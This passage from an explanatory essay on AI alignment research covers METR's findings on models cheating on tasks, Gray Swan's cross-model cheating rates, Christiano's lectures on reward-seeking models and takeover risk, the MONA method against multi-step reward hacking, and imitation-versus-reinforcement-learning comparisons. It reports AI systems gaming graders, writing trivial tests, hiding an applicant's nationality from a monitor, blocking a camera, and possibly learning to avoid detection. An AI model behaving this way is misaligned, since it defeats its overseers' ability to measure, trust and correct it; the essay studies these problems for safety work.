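The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours with it counted as success, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) with those attempts left out. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and notes that the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

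METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch worse tendencies too. It warned that a later model that visibly misbehaved far less could be more worrying, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat. The figures came from the security company Gray Swan, which ran 25 scenarios. According to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*, an Albanian news report, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This large spread suggests that current training doesn't inevitably produce frequent cheating. But a low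 rate on known scenarios can't show whether a model no longer pursues a high score or has learned which kinds of cheating people look for.

Christiano took the pessimistic view in three lectures in November 2026, speaking for himself although he was by then on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published version, summarises him as claiming that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Christiano described the available fixes as promising but partial. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

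*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from the same month, presents the view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

"Want high scores" describes the late o3 version and Anthropic's deliberately flawed model quite well, but Yudelson and Ivanov's models less well. Christiano's argument is about the trend, and the o3 results support it because sensitivity to the grader rose during training. They don't show that imitating an assisted person would have produced a better goal at the same level of ability.

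### Rewarding one step at a time

A designer who wants the benefits of a score can limit how far ahead the learner is rewarded for planning. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes this as a defence against cheating that takes several steps. The learner maximises only the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's score for how useful that step seems likely to be later.

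Suppose a program first writes tests and then writes code to pass them. Valid tests earn 1 point whether they are thorough or trivial, and code that passes earns another. If thorough tests give a 60 percent chance of passing and trivial ones guarantee it, ordinary reinforcement learning compares

thorough: 1 + 0.6 = 1.6
trivial: 1 + 1 = 2

and favours the trivial tests. MONA replaces the second term with the overseer's approval. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.5 and trivial ones 0.1, the totals are 1.5 and 1.1. Even an overseer who can't tell the tests apart would give both the same approval, and the program would gain nothing from making the tests easy. MONA therefore removes the incentive for this trick without requiring anyone to detect it.

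The Google DeepMind team tested the method in three settings.

| Setting | What ordinary reinforcement learning taught | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then code | Write correct but very easy tests | Write varied tests that represent the problem |
| Deciding on loan applications | Hide the applicant's nationality in notes so that a monitor misses it | Decide without using nationality |
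| Moving blocks on a grid, watched by a camera | Block the camera and score twice | Score with one block |

The first two experiments used a version of Gemini and lasted two steps. The third used a toy world with longer sequences. MONA avoided the cheating that ordinary reinforcement learning produced in these settings. In the coding experiment, it scored lower during training but higher on high-quality tests that the learner never saw, and the researchers plotted this pattern for ten runs of each method. The comparison is unusually fair because both methods had the same model, tasks and access to information. However, it compares two uses of reward and does not include an imitator.

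MONA lowers performance by giving up strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee. A Go program trained this way probably wouldn't learn Move 37, because a human overseer would have thought it was a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025 because they judged the risks from those systems to be still limited. The cheating reported since then has made MONA look more worth the lost performance.

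MONA also leaves some of the danger in place. The learner can still earn undeserved approval with a single flattering answer or by misleading the overseer about the current step. The approval also mustn't depend on what happened after the learner acted. When the researchers let it, cheating over several steps could return. This condition conflicts with Silver and Sutton's advice to reward agents for real consequences.

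MONA is close to the approval-directed agents that Christiano described in 2014, and to the approval-based design in the earlier table. The overseer could be *H* assisted by copies of *X*. With better help, the overseer could foresee more good strategies, so MONA would lose less performance.

### What imitation costs in ability

The safety of imitation matters less if imitators are too weak to compete with systems trained by reinforcement learning. Most direct comparisons of the two methods use mathematics, because software can check the answers and give reinforcement learning a reliable score.

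One of the closest comparisons of imitation and reward training comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, which trained the same 8-billion-parameter model both ways in 2025. The model began at 55.0 percent on AIME 2024, a contest for strong high-school students. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 GPU-hours. Imitating a larger model through on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent and took 1,800 GPU-hours. Imitation can therefore beat reward training with about a tenth of the GPU-hours, given a better model to imitate. That total excludes the compute used to produce the larger model, which had itself been through reward training.

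Imitation works badly when the teacher is weaker than the student. Feng and colleagues trained a student that scored 56.7 on the same contest to match a smaller model that scored 51.3, and the student's score fell to roughly 50. *X* would presumably also get worse if the amplified system ever became weaker than *X*, so whether the amplified system stays ahead matters for both safety and ability.

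Feng and colleagues then copied only what reward training had changed in the smaller model. They compared that model's probabilities from before and after its reinforcement learning, and pushed the student in the same direction. In the ideal case, the student's new probability for an answer is proportional to

student × (teacher after / teacher before)^(1/α)

where α sets how strongly the student stays close to its original behaviour. For example, if training raised the small model's probability for a good answer from 20 to 40 percent, and α is 1, the student's own probability for that answer doubles before the final rescaling. It doesn't get pulled towards 40 percent.

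| Student | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

All three students scored well above the small model, which got 51.3 and 37.5 on the two contests. The transfer to the 1.7-billion-parameter student took about four hours on eight GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours. Another group got a comparable result by using reinforcement learning directly on that student, which took at least a week on 32 GPUs. The 32 GPU-hours don't include training the small model with reward.

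Here a weak supervisor improves a stronger student through reward rather than imitation. Feng and colleagues show that, under the usual form of reinforcement learning, the before-and-after ratio is equivalent to the reward that trained the small model, so the student in effect maximises that reward indirectly. If the small model had learned to exploit a faulty test, the ratio would encode that behaviour too.

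Reward training typically samples several attempts at a problem and reinforces the better ones, so the model learns nothing when every attempt fails. Demonstrations can help by making success more likely. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, 16 attempts have a 0.16 percent chance of including a success. A hint that raises the success rate to one in ten raises that chance to 81 percent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses a small amount of guidance from a teacher in this way, then reinforces the new reasoning with reward. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that reward creates new abilities when something else, such as search or new information, first brings the right behaviour within reach. Demonstrations from an assisted person could do the same.

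An experiment with weak critics comes closer to the full loop of iterated amplification. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weaker model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. They then trained the strong model to give answers like its revised ones without seeing the criticism. The strong model with its critic corresponds to the amplified system, and training the model to answer without the critic corresponds to distillation. The researchers repeated the process with fresh answers and criticism, and report that the strong model kept improving over the rounds.

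Before any training, criticism from a model that scored only 40.00 percent on its own raised the strong model's score on 60 contest problems from 71.67 to 75.00 percent, a gain of two problems. The gain was larger on a test of following instructions, from 61.61 to 72.11 percent, but only the model with a critic got a second attempt. With sixteen tries per question, the strong model scored 77.82 percent without criticism, 90.76 with ordinary criticism, and 87.99 even with criticisms chosen because they had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Much of the benefit on that test may therefore have come from trying again.

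The training rounds also relied on more than weak supervision, because Jin and colleagues kept a criticism only if it led to an answer known to be correct. Iterated amplification is supposed to work where nobody has such answers. Without that filter, the training data would include misleading criticism, which their results show can make answers worse. They also point to earlier work in which strong models satisfied a weak supervisor on questions the supervisor understood but remained misaligned on the others.
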